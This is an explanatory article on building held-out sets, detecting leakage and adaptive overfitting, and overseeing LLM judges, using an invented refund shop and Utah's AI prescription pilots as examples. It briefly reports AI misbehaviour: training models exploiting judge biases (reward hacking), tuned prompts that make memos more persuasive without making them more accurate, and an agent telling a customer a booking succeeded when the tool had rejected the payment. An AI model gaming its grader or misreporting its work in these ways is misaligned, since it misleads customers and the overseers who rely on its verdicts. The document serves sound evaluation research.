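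In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this uncertainty by planting known biases in a judge, so they can identify when a model in training starts to exploit one. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge from another model family rejects.

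The same comparison works for a tuned prompt. In Lumer and colleagues' study, the judge that checked whether pages supported claims disagreed with a person on 9 of 45 citations and was too lenient on 7 of them. Tuning could have exploited that leniency, but the gain from tuning was 0.129 when Claude Opus 4.8 regraded 12 tasks, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. Twelve tasks are too few to rule out exploitation, though they show no sign of it. The shop could have a clerk with the policy and payment records regrade a sample of refunds handled under the old and new prompts. If the judge's scores improve and the clerk's don't, the new prompt has probably made the memos more convincing without making the refunds more accurate.

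## How should held-out sets be built, used and retired?

The shop tunes two prompts, one for the agent that handles refunds and writes memos, and one for the judge that grades that work. The shop rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge's verdicts match the clerks' labels. Either prompt may work better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones, so the shop needs held-out cases for both.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect in a grader when they used GEPA to tune a citation-checking prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Balanced accuracy rose by 10 points, from 70.0% to 80.0%, on the 200 references that GEPA used to choose the prompt, but by only 5.9 points, from 70.2% to 76.1%, on 831 held-out references. On these held-out references, the share of genuine references the checker got wrong fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the share of faulty ones it missed rose from 12.9% to 25.4%.

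### Why one set cannot do every job

Suppose the shop uses the same 500 requests for everything. If clerks' labels on those requests guided the rubric, the judge will look more accurate on them than it is on other requests, and any correction based on its measured error rates will be wrong.

The agent and the judge could share a test set once, if the shop had tuned neither prompt on it. If the judge passes too many wrong refunds, the shop will want to read those cases and rewrite the rubric. The set is then no longer a fair test of the judge, and anyone who read those cases also knows where the agent failed.

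Tuning the agent can change the judge's error rates, so the shop should first tune the judge and freeze its prompt, then tune the agent. It should then run the finished agent on the judge's test requests and have clerks label the results.

In an invented example, the shop has 2,600 past requests that it can replay in a copy of its systems:

| Set | Requests | Purpose | What the people tuning may see |
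|---|---|---|---|
| Agent feedback | 300 | rewriting the agent's prompt | everything |
| Agent validation | 200 | choosing between versions | total scores |
| Grader feedback | 300 | rewriting the rubric | trajectories and clerks' labels |
| Grader validation | 200 | choosing between rubrics | the two error rates |
| Grader test | 600 | measuring the judge's errors | the result, once both prompts are final |
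| Agent test | 500 | measuring the finished agent | the result, once |
| Reserve | 500 | replacing a used test set | nothing |

The validation sets are still tuning sets, because their scores are used to choose between versions. If 10% of refunds are wrong, the grader test will contain about 60 wrong refunds, roughly the minimum needed to show that the false-pass rate is below 5%.

Clerks would label 1,100 trajectories for the grader and perhaps 200 from the agent test. At five minutes each, that is about 108 hours. If the shop can't spare that time, it could write the rubric once and not revise it, which would save 500 labels without shrinking either test.

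### Keeping related cases together

Assigning requests at random puts near-copies in both the tuning and test sets. A customer may write three times about the same broken kettle, and a prompt tuned on the first message will probably handle the other two. All of a customer's requests should therefore go into the same set. Quinn and colleagues had a similar problem because two agents had attempted the same τ-bench tasks. They kept all runs of a task in the same set, so no task appeared in both tuning and testing.

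The right grouping depends on what will be new when the agent is in use.

| Keep together | Near-copies this separates | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | repeated messages about one order | the agent will serve new customers |
| Document | memos that rely on the same policy | the agent will work with unfamiliar policies |
| Topic | requests about the same kind of product or fault | the shop will sell new kinds of product |
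| Date | requests from the same sale or season | products, prices or customers change over time |

The shop doesn't need to hold out whole policy documents, because it has only one and its agent will use it every day, but a company that sells the agent to other shops does. The shop could sensibly tune on older requests and test on newer ones, leaving out of the test any requests from customers who also appear in the older set.

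Related cases also carry less information than their number suggests. With k requests per customer and a correlation of r between the results for one customer, n requests are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. If 500 test requests come from 50 customers with ten each, and r is 0.2, they are worth about 179.

### How overlap survives in a hidden set

*HALLMARK*, the benchmark of Kim and colleagues, has two public sets and a hidden one. Its faulty references are altered versions of real papers. No faulty reference in either public set alters a paper that appears as a genuine reference in the other. But in the hidden set, 109 of the 244 faulty references (45%) alter a paper that appears as a genuine reference in the public data. Seventy of those papers are in the development set and 39 are in the public test set.

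A search for identical entries would miss this overlap, because the altered entries differ from their originals. Kim and colleagues found it by matching DOIs and titles. A checker that had memorised the public references could notice that a hidden title is one word off without being any better at checking unfamiliar papers. The researchers therefore treat the hidden set as a test of new alterations to partly familiar papers.

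The shop could make the same mistake with planted faults. A faulty trajectory and its clean version belong in the same set. If the faulty one is in the test set and the clean one is in the tuning set, the judge's prompt may already contain details of the test case.

Extra fields can leak answers as well. Nearly every entry in the hidden set includes a web address, which a checker could open instead of verifying the reference. Kim and colleagues stripped the addresses whenever they passed an entry to a checker, but one script read the files directly and skipped that step. This affected at most 7 of 1,119 references for any checker in the main results. They now remove the address when they build the entry, which is safer because later scripts can't pass it on by mistake. A field such as "payment later reversed" in a refund ticket needs to be removed at the same stage.

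### Looking for leaked cases

The metadata in *HALLMARK* also contains marker strings, which are unique, meaningless pieces of text. A model that reproduces one has almost certainly memorised part of the file during training. No model did so in the published results, but this is weak reassurance, since a model could learn the cases without repeating the marker.

Markers also test only what is in the model's weights, which prompt tuning doesn't change. A tuned prompt stores leaked cases as readable text, so the shop can search it for order numbers, names, unusual amounts and long phrases from any case. Kim and colleagues told their rewriting model not to copy authors, titles or citation keys, or to use statistics about the dataset. The ban on statistics is easy to overlook, but a judge told that 10% of refunds are wrong might agree better with the labels in this set and do worse when that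 rate changes.

Searching a prompt for copied test cases misses paraphrases, but new variants of those cases can expose them. Suppose a tuning case has a customer asking a shop for a refund after 20 days, under a clause that allows 30. The shop changes 20 to 45, so the refund should now be refused. A model whose prompt contains the original case may still approve it. Such variants can reveal memorised answers, but they can't replace requests from new customers because they cover the same subject as the original.

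### A judge tuned on known outcomes

Quinn and colleagues' method, RubricForge, uses GEPA to rewrite a judge's rubric, with τ-bench's recorded outcomes as gold labels. They used 85 trajectories to rewrite the rubric, 26 to choose the final version and 62 to test it. A small Qwen model was both agent and judge.

The judge's verdicts matched the outcomes in 20 of the 26 validation trajectories, up from 17, and in 48 of the 62 test trajectories, up from 45. The test gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). Three more correct verdicts raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points on the validation set and by 4.8 on the larger test set.

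The headline false-pass rates, 0.115 for the new rubric and 0.173 for the generic one, are the 6 and 9 false passes in 52 failed runs mentioned earlier. The three failed runs that only the generic rubric passed were all airline runs. In one, the booking tool rejected the payment amount, but the agent told the customer it had made the booking. The new rubric requires evidence that the agent fulfilled the request, and false passes rose from 6 to 7 when the researchers removed that criterion. The improvement therefore has a plausible cause, but it almost disappeared on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where the new rubric had 22 false passes in 47 failed runs and the generic one had 23.

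The validation set was a poor basis for choosing a rubric. Only 4 of its 26 runs were successes, so a judge that marked every run a failure would have matched 22 outcomes, two more than the winning rubric did. The shop should include similar numbers of right and wrong refunds in its grader validation set and compare the error rates on the two groups.

### When the validation set is too small

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tuned the prompts of a panel of three AI judges that decides whether evidence supports a claim. Two tuned versions each got 16 of 24 development cases right. On 120 held-out cases, one got 71 right (59.2%), the other 61 (50.8%), and the untuned panel 64 (53.3%).

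The small size of the development set explains most of this result, which Ji presents as overfitting. A gap of 8.3 points is two cases in 24, and chance can easily hide a gap that small. The untuned panel also scored lower on the held-out cases than the 62.5% it scored on the development cases, so the held-out cases were probably harder. The weaker version had gained only one development case.

Ji then introduced a selection problem by comparing seven tuned versions of the panel on the 120 cases. The best version beat the untuned panel by seven cases. The p-value for that gain is 0.016 on its own but about 0.11 after correction for seven comparisons, and rerunning the untuned panel changed its score by about 3.3 points. Ji tested the winner again on another 120 cases, where it gained 5.0 points. The second test is better evidence because those cases weren't used to choose the winner.

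### What each look gives away

A look at a held-out set is any result from it that somebody could act on. Quinn and colleagues removed each criterion from their finished rubric in turn and regraded the test runs. Without the criterion on tool use, the judge agreed with 49 outcomes instead of 48 and made 5 false passes instead of 6. They kept the full rubric; switching to the shorter one would have meant using the test set for tuning.

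Looks are cheap if the shop fixes all the versions in advance. For a single version, the chance that its score on n held-out cases differs from its true pass rate by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2nτ²). For m versions, the chance that any of the scores is that far off is at most m times as large. Setting this chance to 5% gives

τ = √(ln(2m/0.05) / 2n)

With 500 cases, the margin is ±6.1 points for one version, ±8.2 for 20 and only ±10.3 for 1,000.

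The formula no longer holds if the shop uses earlier scores to design the next version. Suppose the shop tests 100 rules, each of which approves or refuses refunds at random, on 500 held-out requests. If it only reports the best rule, that rule will score about 56%. If it reverses every rule that scored below 50% and lets all 100 vote, the vote will score about 64% on the same requests. On new requests, the best rule and the vote would each be right half the time. From the 100 scores, the shop learned how each rule happened to match these particular requests, and the vote combined those chance matches.

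In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with artificial data in *The reusable holdout*. They generated 10,000 held-out records with 10,000 attributes each, none of them related to the label to be predicted. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and held-out data, then built a classifier from the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training data. It scored over 63% on the held-out records, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Cross-validation, which rotates the cases used for testing, does not solve this problem if the same data are used both to select the attributes and to test the result.

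*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by the same researchers, reports that the number of cases a team needs grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if the team fixes those questions in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the team sees exact averages, the number of cases grows in direct proportion to the number of questions.

A companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives a way to count what the looks reveal. If the earlier answers could have come out in K different ways, the chance of a misleading next result is at most K times what it would be on an untouched set. K therefore takes the place of m in the formula above. For 500 held-out cases and ten earlier looks, this gives:

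| What each earlier look showed | Possible histories (K) | Margin for the next result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | ±6.1 points |
| pass or fail | 2¹⁰ | ±10.3 points |
| the exact score | 501¹⁰ | ±25.7 points |
| the verdict on every request | 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ | no useful limit |

These are worst cases, and ordinary prompt tuning rarely exploits a set so efficiently. They are still a good reason to report only what the decision requires. Ten pass-or-fail results can allow about as much overfitting to the set as testing 1,000 versions fixed in advance, and one list of failed requests can allow more than ten exact scores do.

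### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the team and the held-out set:

1. The team submits a version, and the algorithm calculates its average score on the tuning set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the tuning score. The team learns only that the two are close.
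3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out score with noise added and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a version scores 88% on the tuning set and 86% on the held-out set, the answer will usually be 88%. If it scores 79% on the held-out set, the answer might be 80%, and the team has used part of its budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any member. If no single case has much influence on the answers, the team can't easily fit a prompt to particular cases.

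In the experiment with meaningless attributes, Thresholdout reported an accuracy close to the true 50%. When the researchers made 20 attributes informative, the same procedure still found a good classifier. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size.

However, the constants in the proof are so large that the formulas require about 5.7 million held-out cases for 20 questions, a budget of five failures and a margin of 10 points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and warn that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Prompt tuning on small sets would also exhaust the budget quickly. In Lumer and colleagues' study of a research agent, the winning prompt scored about 9 points higher on validation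 than on the test, enough to exceed a 4-point threshold.

Thresholdout assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases, that each result is an average of scores between 0 and 1, and that nobody sees the held-out set except through the algorithm. Several requests from one customer violate the first assumption, and so does a change in the refund policy. The algorithm also can't correct for a lenient judge.

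It is unclear whether evaluation teams use this method in practice. Quinn and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Ji report results from ordinary held-out sets. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* mentions a related method for the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers an alternative that can test a wider class of hypotheses and is intended for confirming a finding before publication.

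A simpler method from the companion paper suits the shop better. The team defines a check beforehand, learns only whether each version passes it, and retires the set after a fixed number of failures. If the limit is three failures, 20 versions can produce only 211 pass/fail histories before the set retires. With 500 requests, the margin for the next result is then ±9.5 points, compared with ±35.8 after 20 exact scores.

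### When to retire a set

A leak is the clearest reason to retire a held-out set. A team should stop using the set as a test if a prompt contains details from its cases, or if someone has changed a prompt after reading failures from the set. The team should also decide how many times it will check results on the set before it checks them for the first time, because a team close to a good result will want to try again.

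A set can go out of date without any leak. If the shop shortens the period in clause 4.2 from 30 days to 14, the gold label for a refund after 20 days becomes wrong. The shop can relabel such cases, but if customers now ask about different products or problems, it needs new cases. A set also becomes less useful when every version passes nearly all of it, since 495 and 497 correct out of 500 are practically the same.

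Wrong labels are usually a reason to repair a set before replacing it. An audit of *HALLMARK*'s development set found that 27 references labelled as faulty were real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8, so correcting the labels turned these flags from correct detections into false positives. Kim and colleagues published a log of the changed labels and gave the corrected data a new version number. A team that saves every verdict can rescore its old results against corrected labels without rerunning anything.

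Replacing a set makes old and new scores hard to compare. If two equally good versions each pass 90% of refunds, their scores on two different sets of 500 can easily differ by 3.7 points. If both run on the same 500 requests and get different verdicts on 5% of them, that margin shrinks to about 2 points. The shop should therefore run the outgoing version on the new set to get a baseline for the next version.

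Keeping the old set doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the hosting company may change the model. Between May and September 2026, Opus 4.7's false-fail rate on the same *HALLMARK* set rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. The shop should rerun the old and new versions at about the same time instead of relying on a months-old score.

Retired cases are still useful for tuning, and the ones the agent once failed can show whether a new prompt brings back an old error. The shop should start collecting the next reserve as soon as it opens the current one, since finding another 500 requests from customers who aren't in any other set could take months.

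## Who should review the grader, when, and with what powers?

A held-out set protects the shop only if somebody keeps it away from the people who tune the prompts. A developer who has spent a month on the refund agent wants to release it and has read most of its failures. If that developer also picks the test cases, settles disputed labels and decides when to stop testing, those decisions can each look reasonable and still all favour release.

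Rechecking just the unfavourable results can raise an approval rate but never lower it. In Utah, Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions and the company's own physicians review its decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician then reviewed those the first had questioned, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The renewals that the first physician had accepted got no second review. If a second physician had rejected just 5% of those, only about 86% of the renewals would have had two approvals.

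The physicians also thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and a co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, it may use the same physicians' opinions both to guide the tuning and to measure the result. The state has started an independent review.

### Dividing the work

The refund shop could divide the work like this:

| Job | Who could do it | What they may see | What they decide |
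|---|---|---|---|
| Own the rubric | head of accounts | everything except the test sets | what counts as a wrong refund |
| Tune the prompts | developer | feedback cases and validation scores | which version to submit |
| Label cases | two clerks | the trajectory, policy and payment record, but not the judge's verdict | whether each refund is right |
| Keep the test sets | someone in finance | the test cases | when a test runs and when a set retires |
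| Approve the release | operations manager | results for each type of error | whether to release, block or pause the agent |

The head of accounts owns the rubric because that department has to recover the money when a refund is wrong. A developer who owned it could raise the score by changing the definition of an error. The clerks shouldn't discuss test cases with the developer until the test set is retired.

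At Anthropic, a dedicated team owns the shared testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the tests. The company found this more effective than the other arrangements it tried. This arrangement makes sense during development, when quick feedback from people who know the product matters more than secrecy. For the release decision, the shop still needs a test that the product team doesn't run.

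### When one or two people do everything

A small team can't fill five jobs, but it can get some of the same protection through timing. If the developer freezes the prompt on Friday and tests it on requests that arrive the following week, nobody can have tuned the prompt on those requests.

Before the test, the developer should also write down the pass mark and how many times they plan to check the results, and send the note to someone outside the project. That person could then see any change of plan, though the note wouldn't prevent one. If a clerk labels runs from the old and new versions, the developer can mix the runs and remove the version names. For a costly decision, the shop could hire an outside accountant, who could label about 90 cases in a working day at five minutes each.

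Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. That many tasks is enough to notice that a new prompt has broken something, but too few to show that a grader's false-pass rate is below 5%.

### A judge that changed under the same name

A team can also lose control of its grader without changing anything. Kim and colleagues ran their citation test on two Claude models in May 2026 and again in September, using the same model names, prompt, references and settings.

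| Model and error | May | September |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, genuine references flagged | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Opus 4.7, faulty references missed | 24.8% | 9.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, genuine references flagged | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, faulty references missed | 21.9% | 8.4% |

Both models became stricter, but a team that watched only F1 would have seen only an improvement, because both models' scores rose. Suppose a conference uses Opus to check 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty. Opus would have flagged about 86 references in May and about 169 in September. People would have to review all 83 additional flags, and only three would be correct.

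Old error rates would also make a corrected score wrong. If 98% of the references were genuine and the conference corrected September's verdicts with May's error rates, it would conclude that only about 86% were genuine.

Kim and colleagues attribute the change to the endpoint, the online service that answers requests sent to a given model name. They reached the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and have not repeated the comparison on Anthropic's own service, so the cause could be a change to the model or to how a host ran it. Either change would matter to a customer who relies on the verdicts.

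Error rates can also understate how many of a grader's verdicts changed, because some changes cancel out. When the researchers replayed identical inputs, Sonnet gave the same label only 75% of the time and Opus 90%. Yet a change in only about 9% of Sonnet's verdicts could have produced the observed shift in its error rates.

The shop can watch for drift by saving 100 right refunds and 100 wrong ones with their gold labels, and having the judge grade the same refunds every week. A change as large as Opus's would flip about eight of the right refunds from pass to fail. If none flipped the other way, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. The rerun costs little because it needs no new labels.

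Choosing a dated model version helps keep the judge from changing, because a provider can redirect a general name to a newer model. Running the judge on the shop's own computers gives more control, but the software around the model can still affect its verdicts. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged far fewer runs after an update to its serving software.

### Events that should reopen a review

| Event | What may have changed | First step |
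|---|---|---|
| New judge model or host | both error rates | rerun the saved cases |
| New judge prompt or rubric | both error rates | test it on cases that did not guide the rewriting |
| New version of the agent | the mix of errors | label a fresh sample of its runs |
| New kind of request, or a new refund policy | the list of possible errors, and some gold labels | read trajectories before relying on the verdicts |
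| Unexplained jump in the pass rate | the agent, the customers or the judge | rerun the saved cases, then read trajectories |
| Harmful case that passed | nothing, if the grader always had this blind spot | pause the affected payments and look for similar ones |

Even a small wording change belongs on the list. When Kim and colleagues tried four versions of their checking prompt on 150 references, the wording alone changed a model's false-fail rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

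The shop needs to decide in advance how large a change in the weekly pass rate counts as a jump. If it handles 250 refunds a week and the grader normally passes 91.5% of them, chance alone will move the rate by more than 3.5 points about once in 20 weeks. A limit of 5.3 points would give a false alarm only about once in seven years, but would miss smaller changes. The shop could rerun the saved cases when the change passes 3.5 points and call in people when it passes 5.3.

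A surprisingly low score deserves the same attention. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the company fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive software to work with, the score was 95%, though some of the increase may have come from the new software. Anthropic does not accept a score until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts, and it advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week.

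After a harmful case, the shop should find out whether the error got through because of the judge's input, the rubric or the gate. It should also search its payment records for the same fault, because one bad refund doesn't show how many others passed.

### Records that let an outsider repeat a verdict

An outsider reviewing a verdict needs the exact text the judge received, including the trajectory and any policy passages. The record should also give the judge's model version, host and settings, the rubric version, the date, the judge's full answer, and the verdict the software extracted from it. To follow the resulting decision, the outsider also needs the gate's rule and the name of anyone who overrode it.

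With these records, an outsider can recalculate the scores from the saved verdicts and check whether each verdict fits the evidence. Rerunning the judge is a less reliable check, because the model may have changed while its name stayed the same. In that case, the saved answer may be the only evidence of what the judge decided.

Kim and colleagues list what their own records lack. Only three of their 42 published result files contain both the time of the run and a digital fingerprint of the test set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. None of the files includes the version of the checking tool. Another 14 files give the coverage as 100% even though some references received no verdict. In the worst of them, the model had reached a verdict on only 78% of the references. They published the individual verdicts for most of their checkers, so outsiders can still recalculate those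 scores.

Privacy limits what an outsider may see. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract for another prescribing pilot in Utah, lets state-approved auditors receive patient-level data only after the company has removed identifying details. The AI in that pilot assesses acne from photographs of the patient's face, which are hard to anonymise. Without the photographs, an auditor could check whether the AI refused patients under 18, but not whether it judged the acne correctly.

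### Utah's staged checks

That pilot began in October 2026, when Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne under three stages of physician review, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages:

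| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 100 | two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | up to 500 | a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | later patients | a physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every escalation and side effect |

To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The AI must also never have missed a hard stop, a rule that blocks a prescription or sends the patient to a physician, for instance during pregnancy or in severe cases. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

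These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients provide limited evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The evidence on hard stops depends on how many patients should trigger one. If only five should and the AI stops all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. The company can add to this evidence with made-up patients, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

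The agreement rate may also be inflated. The two physicians review independently of each other, but each is asked to approve a prescription the AI has already written, which could sway them both. In a letter about Doctronic's pilot, the American College of Physicians and its co-signatories argued that agreement between an AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use independently.

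In the second stage, a wrong prescription can reach the patient up to a week before a physician sees it, and in the third, a physician may never see it. If the AI makes the same mistake five times in a month, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of containing none of them. The AI would have to make the mistake 22 times for the sample to have a 90% chance of catching at least one. This much review may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can prescribe only a short list of creams and other topical treatments, but it would be much too little for drugs that can do serious harm before anyone notices.

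Utah has tightened one of its rules for when review can be relaxed. Doctronic's renewal pilot could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, so a good record on one group doesn't reduce review of another. The shop could likewise count ordinary refunds separately from refunds with a restocking fee.

### The power to stop

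In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot and said it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live. State officials defended their vetting process, and the pilot continued. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients, judged against the supervising clinicians' decisions. Whether or not the board was right, it could only object to this pilot, but it gained influence over later ones because the state set up a joint working group with the board and included some of its members in developing the acne pilot.

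The state's AI office has stronger powers. A company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them. In the acne pilot, all parties must sign any change to the safety protocol, so the company can't lower the standard alone, though the state also needs the company's signature to raise it. The office can end the pilot at any time, including if they can't agree.

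Companies must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The shop could adopt a similar rule that lets any clerk pause automatic payments but only the operations manager restart them. A mistaken pause wastes an afternoon's work, so pausing shouldn't require a committee's approval.

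Punishing someone should require more evidence. Kim and colleagues recommend treating a checker's flag as a prompt for human review, because every flag accuses a named author. ICLR had people review flags before it rejected papers over their references. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" to ban an author for a year, and that after the ban it accepts only work that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. The head of arXiv's computer science section announced the details in a social media thread. A penalty this severe should also have a formal page where authors can read the rules.

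### Who reviews the reviewers?

If a clerk checks the judge, someone may have to check the clerk, and someone else may have to check that person. The total work stays limited, even if the chain never ends, when each person rechecks only a fraction of the previous person's labels. Suppose the first clerk labels 200 items, a second clerk rechecks a fifth of those, a third person rechecks a fifth of the second clerk's, and so on. The whole chain adds up to 200/(1 − 0.2) = 250 labels.

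More seriously, every reviewer may make the same mistake. Ten people who read only the refund memo may all believe that clause 7.4 exists. An eleventh who opens the policy can settle the question, because anyone who doubts the answer can check it too.

In Tay's small test of research tools, an automatic checker flagged seven of 100 references from Consensus and Undermind as suspicious. Tay looked up all seven and found that each was a real publication with a problem in its record, such as a missing DOI or an altered title. We could repeat the seven lookups in a few minutes, so we don't have to trust Tay's judgement.

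Each way of ending the chain has limits:

- Records show what a system stored. A payment record settles whether the shop paid $90, but not whether the kettle arrived broken.
- Lookups depend on the source. Tay warns that scholarly databases could take in invented papers, which would then pass the check.
- Outcomes arrive late and can be one-sided. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, while one who receives money by mistake may say nothing. Complaints therefore reveal the shop's false fails much better than its false passes.

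The shop can fill some of this gap with planted faults, whose labels are known in advance. For the questions of judgement that remain, such as whether a memo explains a decision clearly enough, two people can label cases separately, and the rubric owner can settle any differences and write down the reason. The owner's decision could still be wrong, but the shop can apply it consistently and change it later.

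### Is the review worth its cost?

In the earlier audit example, the grader passed 60 wrong refunds in every 1,000, and in 48 of them the agent had skipped the eligibility check. At $90 each, those 48 cost the shop $4,320. If checking a case takes $4 of a clerk's time, an audit of 200 random refunds costs $800 and would almost certainly reveal the problem. A simple program that requires the check would save enough to cover the audit within about 190 refunds, or about 370 if half of those 48 customers deserved the money anyway.

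The full plan in the previous section, with about 1,300 labels, would cost $5,200. Recovering that would take about 1,200 refunds, or 2,400 if half of the payments were deserved. The shop doesn't have to repeat the full plan after every change, since the weekly rerun will often show whether the judge needs more attention.

Missing a bad citation can be much worse than spending the time to check it. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. At two minutes each, looking up all 46 would have taken about an hour and a half. The same amount of checking also finds more errors than it used to. Tay cites a study of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

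Reviewers' time is still limited, and too many flags could lead them to skim. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a checker with few false alarms when errors are rare and reviewers are short of time. They prefer one that misses fewer errors when a miss would have serious consequences, or when reviewers have time to sort through the flags.

Sometimes it is cheaper not to use an automatic grader. If the shop handles fewer than 200 refunds between changes to the grader, a 200-case audit would cost more than having the clerk check every refund before payment.
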